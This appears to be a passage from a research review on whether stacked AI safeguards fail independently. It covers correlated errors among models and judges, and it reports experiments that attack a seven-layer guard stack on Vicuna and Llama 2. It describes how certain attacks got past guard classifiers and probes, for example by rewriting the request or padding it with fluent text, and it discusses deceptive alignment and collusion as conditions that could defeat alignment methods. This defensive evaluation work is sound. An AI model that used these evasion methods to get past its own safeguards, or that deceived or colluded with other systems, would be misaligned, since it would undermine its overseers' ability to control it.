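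Shared origins explained some of the agreement. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for the developer. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often, while a shared developer added only 2.2. Kim and colleagues also found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public information linking the two, so choosing different suppliers does not guarantee different models.

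Kim and colleagues calculated these percentages only from questions that both models got wrong, so the percentages are not miss correlations and don't measure how often both models are wrong. A safeguard typically has two possible verdicts, so two layers that miss the same attack give the same wrong answer, and their agreement rate by this measure is always 100%. The study is better evidence that models make mistakes for similar reasons than of how much protection a second layer adds.

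A measure of similarity that also covers the questions models get right appears in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

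A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more similar. The calculation uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different network architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

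They also asked nine models to grade the answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The test covered only factual correctness, but if the result carries over to judging harm, an output guard similar to the model it protects would be more lenient toward that model's answers. Goel and colleagues also cite an example about safeguards, in which researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training it to refuse. Later work found that the two methods affect the model in similar ways.

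Jailbreaks provide more direct evidence. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open models from three families. Strong jailbreaks transferred better between models with more similar internal representations, and no pair with very similar representations had low transfer. But some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer, so choosing models with different internal representations does not rule out shared weaknesses.

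Panels of language-model judges resemble a stack of guard classifiers more closely, because every judge labels the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For a panel of $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\varphi$, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

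$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

This formula describes votes, but with a veto, any one layer can block an attack, so the attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. Similarly, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while multiplying their error rates would have predicted about 0.004%. Still, the best judge alone was wrong on 28% of the items, and at least one of the other eight was right on most of those, even though the majority vote was barely more accurate than the best judge.

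Coming from the same company explained little of the correlation between models in Kohli's panel. Two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 combinations of models and prompts on a product-labeling task and found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain their shared errors. Using different model families can therefore reduce the correlation, but a substantial amount remains.

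Shared training data could explain the rest, since developers use much of the same public text. But Kim, Goel, Kohli and their colleagues compared existing models, so they could not vary the training data alone. A better test would be to train several guards from one base model, some on the same labeled prompts and others on separate sets. If the guards trained on separate sets failed together as often as those trained on the same prompts, sharing labeled prompts would not be the cause. Repeating the test with different base models would show how much sharing a base model contributes.

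### Assumptions behind alignment methods

Safeguards can also fail together because they rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this possibility for seven techniques meant to make models safe through training or design:

- Training on human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly.
- Training on AI feedback uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
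- Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai include circuit breaking here.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
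- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and developers train a stronger model on the results.

For each technique, they considered seven conditions that might defeat it. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behavior in unrelated areas. They judged the techniques as follows:

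| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Deceptive alignment emerges early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
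| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Safety training generalizes in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that best fit current ways of training models, share almost all their failure conditions, so combining them would add little protection if one of those conditions arose. Dung and Mai see more promise in pairing debate with representation engineering, because each might withstand conditions that defeat the other. According to their table, however, both could still fail if safety training generalizes badly.

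Dung and Mai rely on argument rather than experiments and describe their analysis as exploratory. Some of their judgments are also inconsistent. In their table, deception and collusion are not weaknesses of iterated amplification, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and does not belong among the techniques with the fewest, where they place it. They also count extreme capabilities as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark this as unclear in the table. When they discuss the debate pairing, they treat dangerous generalization as a problem for debate only, which contradicts both the table and the earlier text.

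Even a fully consistent table could not provide a miss correlation, because it doesn't estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different requests. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, so their results don't cover the input and output filters that make up much of a typical stack.

Some of the judgments can be tested. For instance, researchers could take models trained with different techniques, fine-tune each on insecure code, and give them the same harmful requests. If the models misbehaved on different requests, or if only some of them misbehaved, the shared weakness would matter less than the table implies.

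### Hard cases

Layers can fail together without sharing any flaw, simply because some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. A chemistry question might be equally useful to a student and a poisoner, and some requests look harmful only when read together with the answer. Any layer would struggle with such cases, whatever its design. Mistakes in the test set can also make layers appear to fail together, because a harmless request mislabeled as harmful counts as a miss for every layer that correctly lets it through.

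Two of the studies of language models looked for this effect and found little of it. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This shuffling would have preserved a correlation caused by difficulty, but the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on easy items, where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent ones.

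However, the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for language models. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty is a failure rate across a population. If the population is language models, a blind spot they all have counts as difficulty, even if it comes from their shared training data. The estimate therefore depends on whose failures define a hard case. Yang used the failures of other layers and got estimates of 32% to 62% of the correlation between language models, depending on which layers he used and how he counted a miss.

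Grouping cases by difficulty can't show on its own whether the layers share a flaw. If the correlation disappears within each group, the layers may have no common flaw, or the difficulty measure may already reflect one. If the correlation remains, the groups may be so broad that difficulty still varies within them. When Kohli divided the items into ten groups instead of three, the share of the panel's lost accuracy that difficulty explained rose from 6.8% to 13.5%. Changing one component of a layer and rerunning the same prompts gives clearer evidence, because the cases stay the same. For example, a developer could make the likelihood filter use a different model's token probabilities and adjust its threshold to keep its overall miss rate constant. If the filter then missed fewer of the attacks that the probes also miss, the shared model was at least part of the cause.

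## How can one tell whether two layers fail independently?

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that attacking each layer, recording which harmful requests get past it, and correlating the two records doesn't measure the quantity in the joint-miss formula. An adaptive attacker writes new prompts for each layer, so the two records cover the same requests but not the same prompts. An earlier version of their study mistakenly described layers as failing on the same inputs when the inputs differed.

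### Three quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that researchers tend to confuse:

- **Co-vulnerability:** The attacker targets each layer separately, with new prompts each time. Two layers are co-vulnerable on a request if both attacks succeed.
- **Co-failure:** Both layers receive exactly the same prompt, and both let it through. The joint-miss formula applies to this quantity.
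- **Assembled residual:** The attacker targets the whole stack as one system. The residual is the attack success rate.

An invented example shows why none of them determines the others. Four pairs of layers face the same 100 harmful requests. For each request, the separate attacks produce one prompt per layer, or 200 prompts per pair.

| Pair | Requests that get past each layer when attacked separately | Prompts from those attacks that both layers let through | Requests that get past the assembled pair |
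|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0% | 70 |
| C | 80 | 60% | 70 |
| D | 10 | 0% | 70 |

Pair A might be a likelihood filter that only fluent prompts get past and a classifier that only gibberish gets past. An attacker can beat either layer alone on 80 requests, but no prompt beats both because none is both fluent and gibberish. With pair B, an attacker who faces both layers at once finds a new kind of prompt that gets past both, which wasn't needed to beat either layer alone. With pair C, prompts written for one layer usually work on the other too. With pair D, the second layer stops most attacks on its own, but the first layer rewrites prompts and removes the wording that the second would have detected.

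Pairs A and B differ only in the assembled residual, pairs B and C only in co-failure, and pairs B and D only in co-vulnerability. So knowing two of these quantities isn't enough to work out the third.

### Setting up the attacks

A useful test needs attacks that sometimes succeed against the model without added layers. If almost none do, there will be too few misses to correlate. If that model already refuses most harmless requests, the test will also reveal little about the stack's false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that two runs without any layers, one with attacks and one with harmless requests, take little compute and are enough to check for both problems.

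The next step is to set each layer's threshold using harmless text that is not used elsewhere in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose thresholds that blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. Choosing thresholds on the test requests would make the false refusal rate look lower than it would be on new requests.

To measure co-vulnerability, the tester runs a separate attack on each layer and gives the attacker full knowledge of that layer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack, a program recombines sentences from a fixed pool and favors the combinations that bring the model closest to complying. Each attack starts from the prompts the program found for the undefended model, since a real attacker would start with whatever already worked. If the layer blocks a combination, the program can't return it as the final prompt but can still build on it. Discarding blocked combinations could end the search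 early and make the layer look stronger than it is.

To measure co-failure, the tester gives every layer the final prompts from every attack. If the attacks use 100 requests against each of seven layers and the undefended model, each layer receives 800 prompts.

To measure the assembled residual, the tester attacks the whole stack with its layers in the order the developer will use. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare the result with the share of requests for which every separate attack succeeded, and with the attack success rate of the best single layer. Because all the figures cover the same requests, they can count those that get through one arrangement but not the other, which is more informative than comparing two percentages. When one layer stops nearly everything, all these figures are close to zero whatever the other layers do, so it helps to repeat the test without that layer. If no attack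 succeeds, the result applies only to that attack method and number of attempts.

Evaluators should also record which model version answers each call. In Yang's tests, a provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the response that named the model. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) recommends measuring independence again whenever either model changes. Ghanem also advises keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly, because an attacker who learns them can optimize against them.

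### The baseline correlation

Because some requests are harder than others, the results of two rounds of attacks on the same requests will be correlated even if the layers do nothing. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model three times and correlated the results of each pair of runs. The correlations were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62.

This average is the baseline correlation. In this test, a correlation of 0.6 between two layers can't be attributed to the layers, because the attack produced at least that much correlation with no layers present. Without that baseline, 0.6 would normally look like strong evidence of a shared weakness. The comparison doesn't make the layers independent, since the correlation is still far from zero.

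One pair of runs isn't enough to set the baseline. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on a Llama 2 model that refuses more readily, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of layers exceeded it. A third run correlated with them at 0.24 and 0.17, which lowered the average to 0.30. Eight of the 21 pairs of layers then exceeded the baseline. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studied random variation in four attack methods and in the judges that score them, building on earlier evidence that safety tests need several runs.

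Every attack also needs its own random seed, the starting number that determines a program's random choices. If two layers block nothing and the attacks on them use the same seed, the second attack will repeat the first and find the same prompts, so the layers will appear to fail together almost perfectly. An earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study had this flaw. In the corrected version, they gave every attack a different seed and compared the final prompts. At most 2% matched in any comparison.

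A model's answers can change even when the prompt is identical and the model always picks the most probable token. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same prompts again, 6.3% of the answers changed. How the computer grouped the prompts slightly affected the arithmetic, which changed the choice between tokens that were almost tied. The baseline includes both this variation and the variation in the attack.

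Random variation tends to lower a measured correlation, and there is a standard correction for this. It uses each layer's reliability $r$, which is the correlation between repeated attacks on the same layer:

$$\varphi_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\varphi}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, the corrected value was above 1, the maximum for a correlation, for eight of the 21 pairs. They interpret this as a sign that the observed correlations were already as high as the noise allowed. The correction therefore can't replace the comparison with the baseline.

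### Separating difficulty from shared weaknesses

The baseline shows how much correlation the attack produces without any layers, but not how much of the correlation between two layers comes from differences in difficulty. To estimate this, Alotaibi and Ahmed use a random-intercept model:

$$\ln\frac{p_{di}}{1-p_{di}} = \alpha_d + u_i$$

Here $p_{di}$ is the probability that an attack on layer $d$ with request $i$ succeeds. The left side is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The term $\alpha_d$ describes how easily attacks get past layer $d$. The random intercept $u_i$ describes how easily an attacker can get an answer to request $i$, whichever layer is in place. These intercepts are assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance $\sigma_b^2$ estimated from the data.

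The model has no term for a weakness that two particular layers share. It treats their failures on any given request as independent, so it predicts only the correlation that difficulty would produce. If the observed correlation is higher, the excess needs another explanation.

A simplified example shows how large the predicted correlation can be. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0 for two layers, and $u$ is −2 for half of the requests and 2 for the other half. Each layer then misses 12% of attacks on the hard half and 88% on the easy half, or 50% overall. Multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 25%, but the actual rate is 39.5%, which corresponds to a miss correlation of 0.58.

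The statistical model estimates difficulty partly from the layers' own failures, so it would count a weakness shared by all of them as difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also measure difficulty by how often attacks on each request succeed against the undefended model. They then calculate the remaining correlation between two layers after accounting for this rate. The layers don't affect the rate, but it is a crude measure. With three runs per request, it can take only four values, and requests with the same rate may still differ in difficulty.

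### Checking whether a layer changes anything

If two layers receive the same prompts and neither blocks any of them, the user gets the model's own answer every time, so the layers have identical records and a correlation of 1. Neither layer did anything, yet they appear to share exactly the same weakness. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, a likelihood filter and a probe early in the network both let through all 800 shared prompts.

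To detect this, they also gave the shared prompts to the undefended model and correlated each layer's record with the model's. A correlation of 1 means that the layer changed no outcomes. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the correlation between the two layers was within 0.04 of the lower of their correlations with the undefended model. The apparent relationships between those layers therefore mostly reflected how few outcomes each one changed.

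The same check can reveal a layer that blocks many prompts without adding protection. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, and the probe's correlation with the undefended model was 0.965.

### Grading the answers

Errors by the model that grades the answers can look like differences or similarities between layers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same prompt to their grader twice, the verdict changed in 4.7% of 6,474 comparisons, although they had set the grader to minimize randomness. Two layers that return the same answer could therefore get different scores. To prevent this, Alotaibi and Ahmed graded each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict wherever that exact text appeared.

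Inconsistent grading also limits how high a correlation the test can detect. For one run, Alotaibi and Ahmed split the grader's verdicts on the same answers into two sets and compared the majority verdicts from each. The correlation averaged 0.93, so most of the gap between 1 and their baseline of 0.62 came from variation in the attack rather than the grader.

Graders also sometimes refuse to give a verdict, because developers train them to avoid harmful material too. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, this happened with 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones from successful attacks. Counting these answers as harmless would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each layer that blocked little, making those layers appear to stop attacks that had succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the 240 answers to a grader from another developer, which judged 167 of them harmful. They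 also recalculated each attack success rate with all 240 counted as harmless, and again with all 240 counted as harmful.

Grading the same answers repeatedly does not correct a grader's consistent bias. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. The share they labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models classified most of the compliant answers as evasive, especially those written as fiction or history, and grading three times changed their compliance counts by at most three answers. A grader that misses harmful stories will record every layer as stopping the same attacks, which can distort the measured correlation between layers.

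High overall agreement can hide this kind of bias. On another 900 answers, one grader never labeled an answer as compliance, yet it agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader 78% of the time because most of the answers were clear refusals. Bin Safi therefore recommends publishing how often a grader uses each label. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recommends reporting results from several judges, and *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a statistical model for testing whether a grader treats particular cases differently from other graders.

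A person should also grade some of the answers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one author labeled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The author agreed with the grader on 79% of a sample of its unanimous verdicts, but no more often than chance on answers where its five verdicts had split. Substituting the human labels lowered the baseline correlation only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.59. But a single annotator who is also an author can't settle which answers are harmful.

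### Multiplication-equivalent layers

A correlation doesn't directly show how much protection a stack provides. Ghanem suggests dividing the observed joint failure rate by the rate expected under independence, so a ratio of 1 means the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and both miss the same 4%, the ratio is 4. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two miss rates, which is 10 for these layers but only 2 for two layers that each miss half of harmful cases. The same ratio can therefore indicate very different degrees of dependence.

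Yang instead converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. In the example,

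$$n = \frac{\ln 0.04}{\ln 0.1} = 1.40$$

The two layers together count as 1.40 multiplication-equivalent layers. They would count as 2 if their misses were independent, and as more than 2 if their misses overlapped less than independence predicts.

This number needs a reference point when the miss rates differ. The joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the best layer, so the lowest possible value, or floor, is

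$$n_{\text{floor}} = \frac{\ln (\min p)}{\ln g}$$

For two layers with equal miss rates, the floor is 1. For layers that miss 5% and 20%, $g$ is still 10%, but the floor is 1.30. The pair counts as 1.30 layers even if the weaker layer stops nothing that the better one misses. Yang therefore also reports how far the result lies between the floor and full independence:

$$\frac{n-n_{\text{floor}}}{k-n_{\text{floor}}}$$

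where $k$ is the actual number of layers. This matters when comparing pairs:

| Miss rates | Joint miss rate | Equivalent layers | Floor | Position between floor and independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 4% | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 5% and 20% | 4% | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.14 |

Both pairs count as 1.40 layers, but adding the second layer cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4% in the first pair, while adding the weaker layer cuts it only from 5% to 4% in the other.

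*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula behind Kohli's effective number of judges describes averaged errors rather than a veto. By that formula, two layers that each miss 1% of harmful cases, with a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to 1.82 independent judges, but under a veto they are equivalent to only 1.48 independent layers.

Neither number measures how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of harmful cases count as exactly 2 multiplication-equivalent layers, but together they let through 81% of those cases. A developer therefore needs the joint miss rate as well.

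### Counting cases sent to a person

Yang's layers could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. A review is neither a catch nor a miss until the person decides, so Yang calculated every result both ways. The choice mattered most for one language model, which sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. It missed 8 actions if reviews counted as catches and 55 if they counted as misses.

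Combining this model with another one gave the following results:

| Reviews count as | Actions the first model missed | Actions both missed | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | 8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| Misses | 55 | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |

When reviews count as catches, the pair appears slightly more independent, but most of the 1.40 comes from the higher floor. The second model stopped only 2 of the 8 actions that the first had missed, compared with 24 of 55 when reviews count as misses. Counting reviews as misses lowers the number of equivalent layers, even though the second model then stops a larger share of the first one's misses.

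Yang found that five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether reviews counted as catches. In each case, counting them favored the model that sent the most actions to a person. That is reasonable if a competent reviewer is available. Otherwise, the model gets credit for protection that the stack doesn't provide. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so couldn't estimate how many of those actions a person would have stopped.

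### When misses are rare

The miss correlation is undefined for a layer that never fails or always fails, because the formula would divide by zero. If a layer fails only once or twice, the correlation exists but is extremely unstable. The guard classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test on Llama 2 let through about 1% of attacks. Correlating its results across three runs gave −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70, so moving one or two misses can change the conclusion completely. The method is less reliable for layers that rarely fail, which are the ones developers most need to know about. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as an unsolved problem.

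The formula for multiplication-equivalent layers has no finite value when no case gets past every layer, because it then contains the logarithm of zero. In that situation, Yang reports only a lower bound, based on the highest joint miss rate that the data plausibly allow.

Testing whether two layers fail independently requires a large sample, even when both layers are moderately weak. Suppose each layer is known to miss 10% of harmful requests. If they never fail together on 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate extends to 3.6%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.29. If they fail together on 10 of 1,000 requests, as independence predicts, the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.09. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 requests, and the 95% intervals around their correlations were typically 0.34 wide.

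### Testing for independence

A statistical test that finds no significant correlation between two layers' failures does not show that the layers are independent, because it might have too few cases to detect a correlation. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that researchers across the sciences often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect, and recommends equivalence testing, which tests whether any effect is too small to matter.

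*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains two one-sided tests, a standard way to test for equivalence. The researcher first sets an upper and a lower limit at the smallest effect that would matter in each direction. One test checks whether the data rule out effects above the upper limit, and the other whether they rule out effects below the lower limit. With the usual 5% error rate, the result supports equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

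Yang used the odds ratio to apply this approach to four pairs, each consisting of a rule layer and a language model. The odds ratio is the odds that the second layer misses a case the first has missed, divided by the odds that it misses a case the first has stopped. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang set the limits at 0.5 and 2. With reviews counted as catches, none of the pairs passed. Three had so few joint misses that their intervals would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth pair's interval, 0.36 to 1.35, extended below the lower limit. Yang therefore concluded that the study had detected no correlation but had not established independence.

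A second test checked whether each correlation was between −0.3 and 0.3. All four pairs passed, but so did two language models whose misses were clearly related, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had included pairs of language models to check whether the limits were strict enough, and rejected the test because this pair passed. One model missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and the other 17%, so their correlation could not have exceeded about 0.27 even if the second had missed everything the first did. The limits therefore have to account for the highest correlation that the miss rates allow. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* also notes that, with small samples, the usual equivalence test for correlations can have a different error rate from the one the researcher chose.

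## What happened when a seven-layer stack was measured?

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured co-vulnerability, co-failure and the assembled residual for one seven-layer stack. Under their main attack, the guard classifier stopped nearly everything, and most of the other layers had almost no effect. A second attack, with about a thirtieth of the budget, got past the guard six times as often.

### The stack and the attacks

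The stack protected two open models from 2023, each with 7 billion parameters. Vicuna-7B has little safety training, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses readily. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 similar harmless ones.

The layers, in order, were a likelihood filter, a statistic for detecting odd tokens, two probes, a guard classifier, a safety prompt, and a vote over perturbed copies of the prompt. One probe used activations from the middle of the network and the other from an earlier depth. The guard classifier had 8 billion parameters and checked both the request and the answer.

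The main attack recombined sentences from a fixed pool into fluent text around the harmful request, and typically tried 720 prompts per request. In the second attack, a language model read the protected model's reply and rewrote its own prompt. It worked on four prompts in parallel for six rounds, or 24 prompts per request. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated both attacks three times, which gave 300 attempts against each layer. They also ran two tests that did not adapt to the defenses, one with the plain requests and one with the same string of optimized gibberish added to each request.

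The study's design limits how far its results apply. Both models are small and old, and the layers around a current commercial model might behave differently. Every attack was a single message, so the study doesn't cover attacks that unfold over a conversation. All the harmful requests came from one benchmark. Each attack followed one strategy, whereas a real attacker could switch to another after failing.

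### What each layer stopped

On Vicuna, each layer alone gave these attack success rates:

| Layer | Main attack | Second attack | Fixed gibberish | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added layer | 74% | 22% | 32% | 7% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0% | 7% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% | 32% | 7% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 29% | 3% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 32% | 3% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
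| Safety prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% | 3% |
| Vote over perturbed copies | 65% | 19% | 5% | 3% |

Under the main attack, five of the layers left the attack success rate within the margin of error of the undefended model's rate. The vote lowered it by nine percentage points, a statistically clear improvement. Only the guard made a large difference.

Which layers work best depends on the attack. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the gibberish string but none of the main attack's fluent prompts. The safety prompt did nothing against the main attack but cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%, lower than with any other layer. A developer who tested only against the main attack would keep the guard and discard the safety prompt, while one who tested only against the second attack might do the reverse.

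### Why a smaller attack got past the guard more often

The second attack succeeded less often than the main one against the undefended model and every layer except the guard, as one would expect from an attacker who tries so few prompts. Against the guard, its success rates in the three repeats were 22%, 17% and 19%, compared with an average of 3% for the main attack. Only the second attack got past the guard in 55 attempts, and only the main attack did in 6. A larger budget can't explain the second attack's higher success rate against the guard, because its budget was smaller.

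Alotaibi and Ahmed found the likely reason in the prompts. The main attack changes the text around a request, and the guard classifies the result as a jailbreak attempt. Trying more combinations helps little if every sentence in the pool contributes to the same recognizable style. The second attack rewrites the request itself until the guard classifies it as harmless, often within a few attempts.

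About 81% of the second attack's attempts failed against the guard, compared with 78% against the model with no added layer, so the guard provided little measurable protection in this test. The comparison is rough because each rate comes from a separate search for prompts.

Other guards' miss rates also vary widely from attack to attack. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, on several kinds of jailbreak. It let through none of the 1,000 jailbreak prompts sampled from a collection of real ones, but 94% of those from TAP, an attack that uses a language model to write prompts. Another guard, WildGuard, checked requests before they reached the model. It let through 2% of the prompts from AutoDAN, a genetic search much like the main attack here, and 50% of those from DrAttack, which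 hides the harmful request in harmless-looking text. A guard's miss rate, and any joint miss rate calculated from it, therefore means little without knowing which attack was used.

### Why an accurate probe blocked no attacked prompts

On ordinary prompts, the middle probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 93% of the time (an AUROC of 0.93). At the threshold the stack used, it blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts that the main attack produced against it.

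AUROC measures how well a detector ranks one particular set of prompts, not how well it ranks prompts that an attacker has rewritten. The attack lowered the probe's score by an average of 66 points per request. The highest-scoring attacked prompt reached −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these prompts would have increased false refusals, which were already high.

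Adding fluent sentences around a harmful request was enough to hide it from the probe, even when the attacker wasn't targeting the probe. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the probe all 800 prompts from the separate attacks, most of which targeted something else, it blocked only 30. Of the 100 prompts written for the undefended model, 76 succeeded without the probe and 75 with it.

One explanation is that the probes learned features that often accompany harmful requests in training data, rather than harmfulness itself. The early probe distinguished two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.87) better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones (0.64), so it mostly detected the source or topic of the text. The middle probe also distinguished the harmless collections fairly well (0.79). *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled experiments that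 other probes relied on trigger words and how instructions were phrased, and that simple methods that count short word sequences performed about as well.

Such features also make thresholds unreliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe's threshold to block 1% of general instructions, but the probe then blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which resemble the harmful ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. Its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They clearly outperformed a word-only method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, so probes can detect more than vocabulary, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts.

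### Separate attacks on each layer

When the main attack targeted each layer separately on Vicuna, the co-vulnerability correlations for the 15 pairs of layers that exclude the guard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated attacks on the undefended model gave a baseline of 0.62, so these correlations may not mean that the layers share weaknesses.

Five pairs exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the baseline differed from one another by 0.094, so the excess was well within random variation. The two probes had the highest correlation, as one would expect from layers that use the same network and training prompts, but their result was still indistinguishable from the baseline.

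Differences between requests explained most of the correlation. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Similarly, their random-intercept model predicted a correlation of 0.487 from difficulty alone, which is 83% of the observed value.

The second attack led to the same conclusion. Its baseline was 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.03. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the average correlation. Because the two attacks are quite different, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one search program.

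The pairs that included the guard had much lower correlations under the main attack, from 0.01 to 0.11, but this doesn't mean that the guard and the other layers caught each other's misses. If one layer misses 3% of attacks and another misses 72%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.11, even if the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one does. The guard and the likelihood filter averaged 0.11, about the maximum, so almost every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

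### The same prompts for every layer

The co-failure test explains why the pairs looked so similar. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every layer the same 800 prompts, four layers returned Vicuna's own answer to almost all of them:

| Layer | Prompts blocked | Vicuna's own answer returned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added layer | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
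| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Token statistic | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Safety prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Vote over perturbed copies | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
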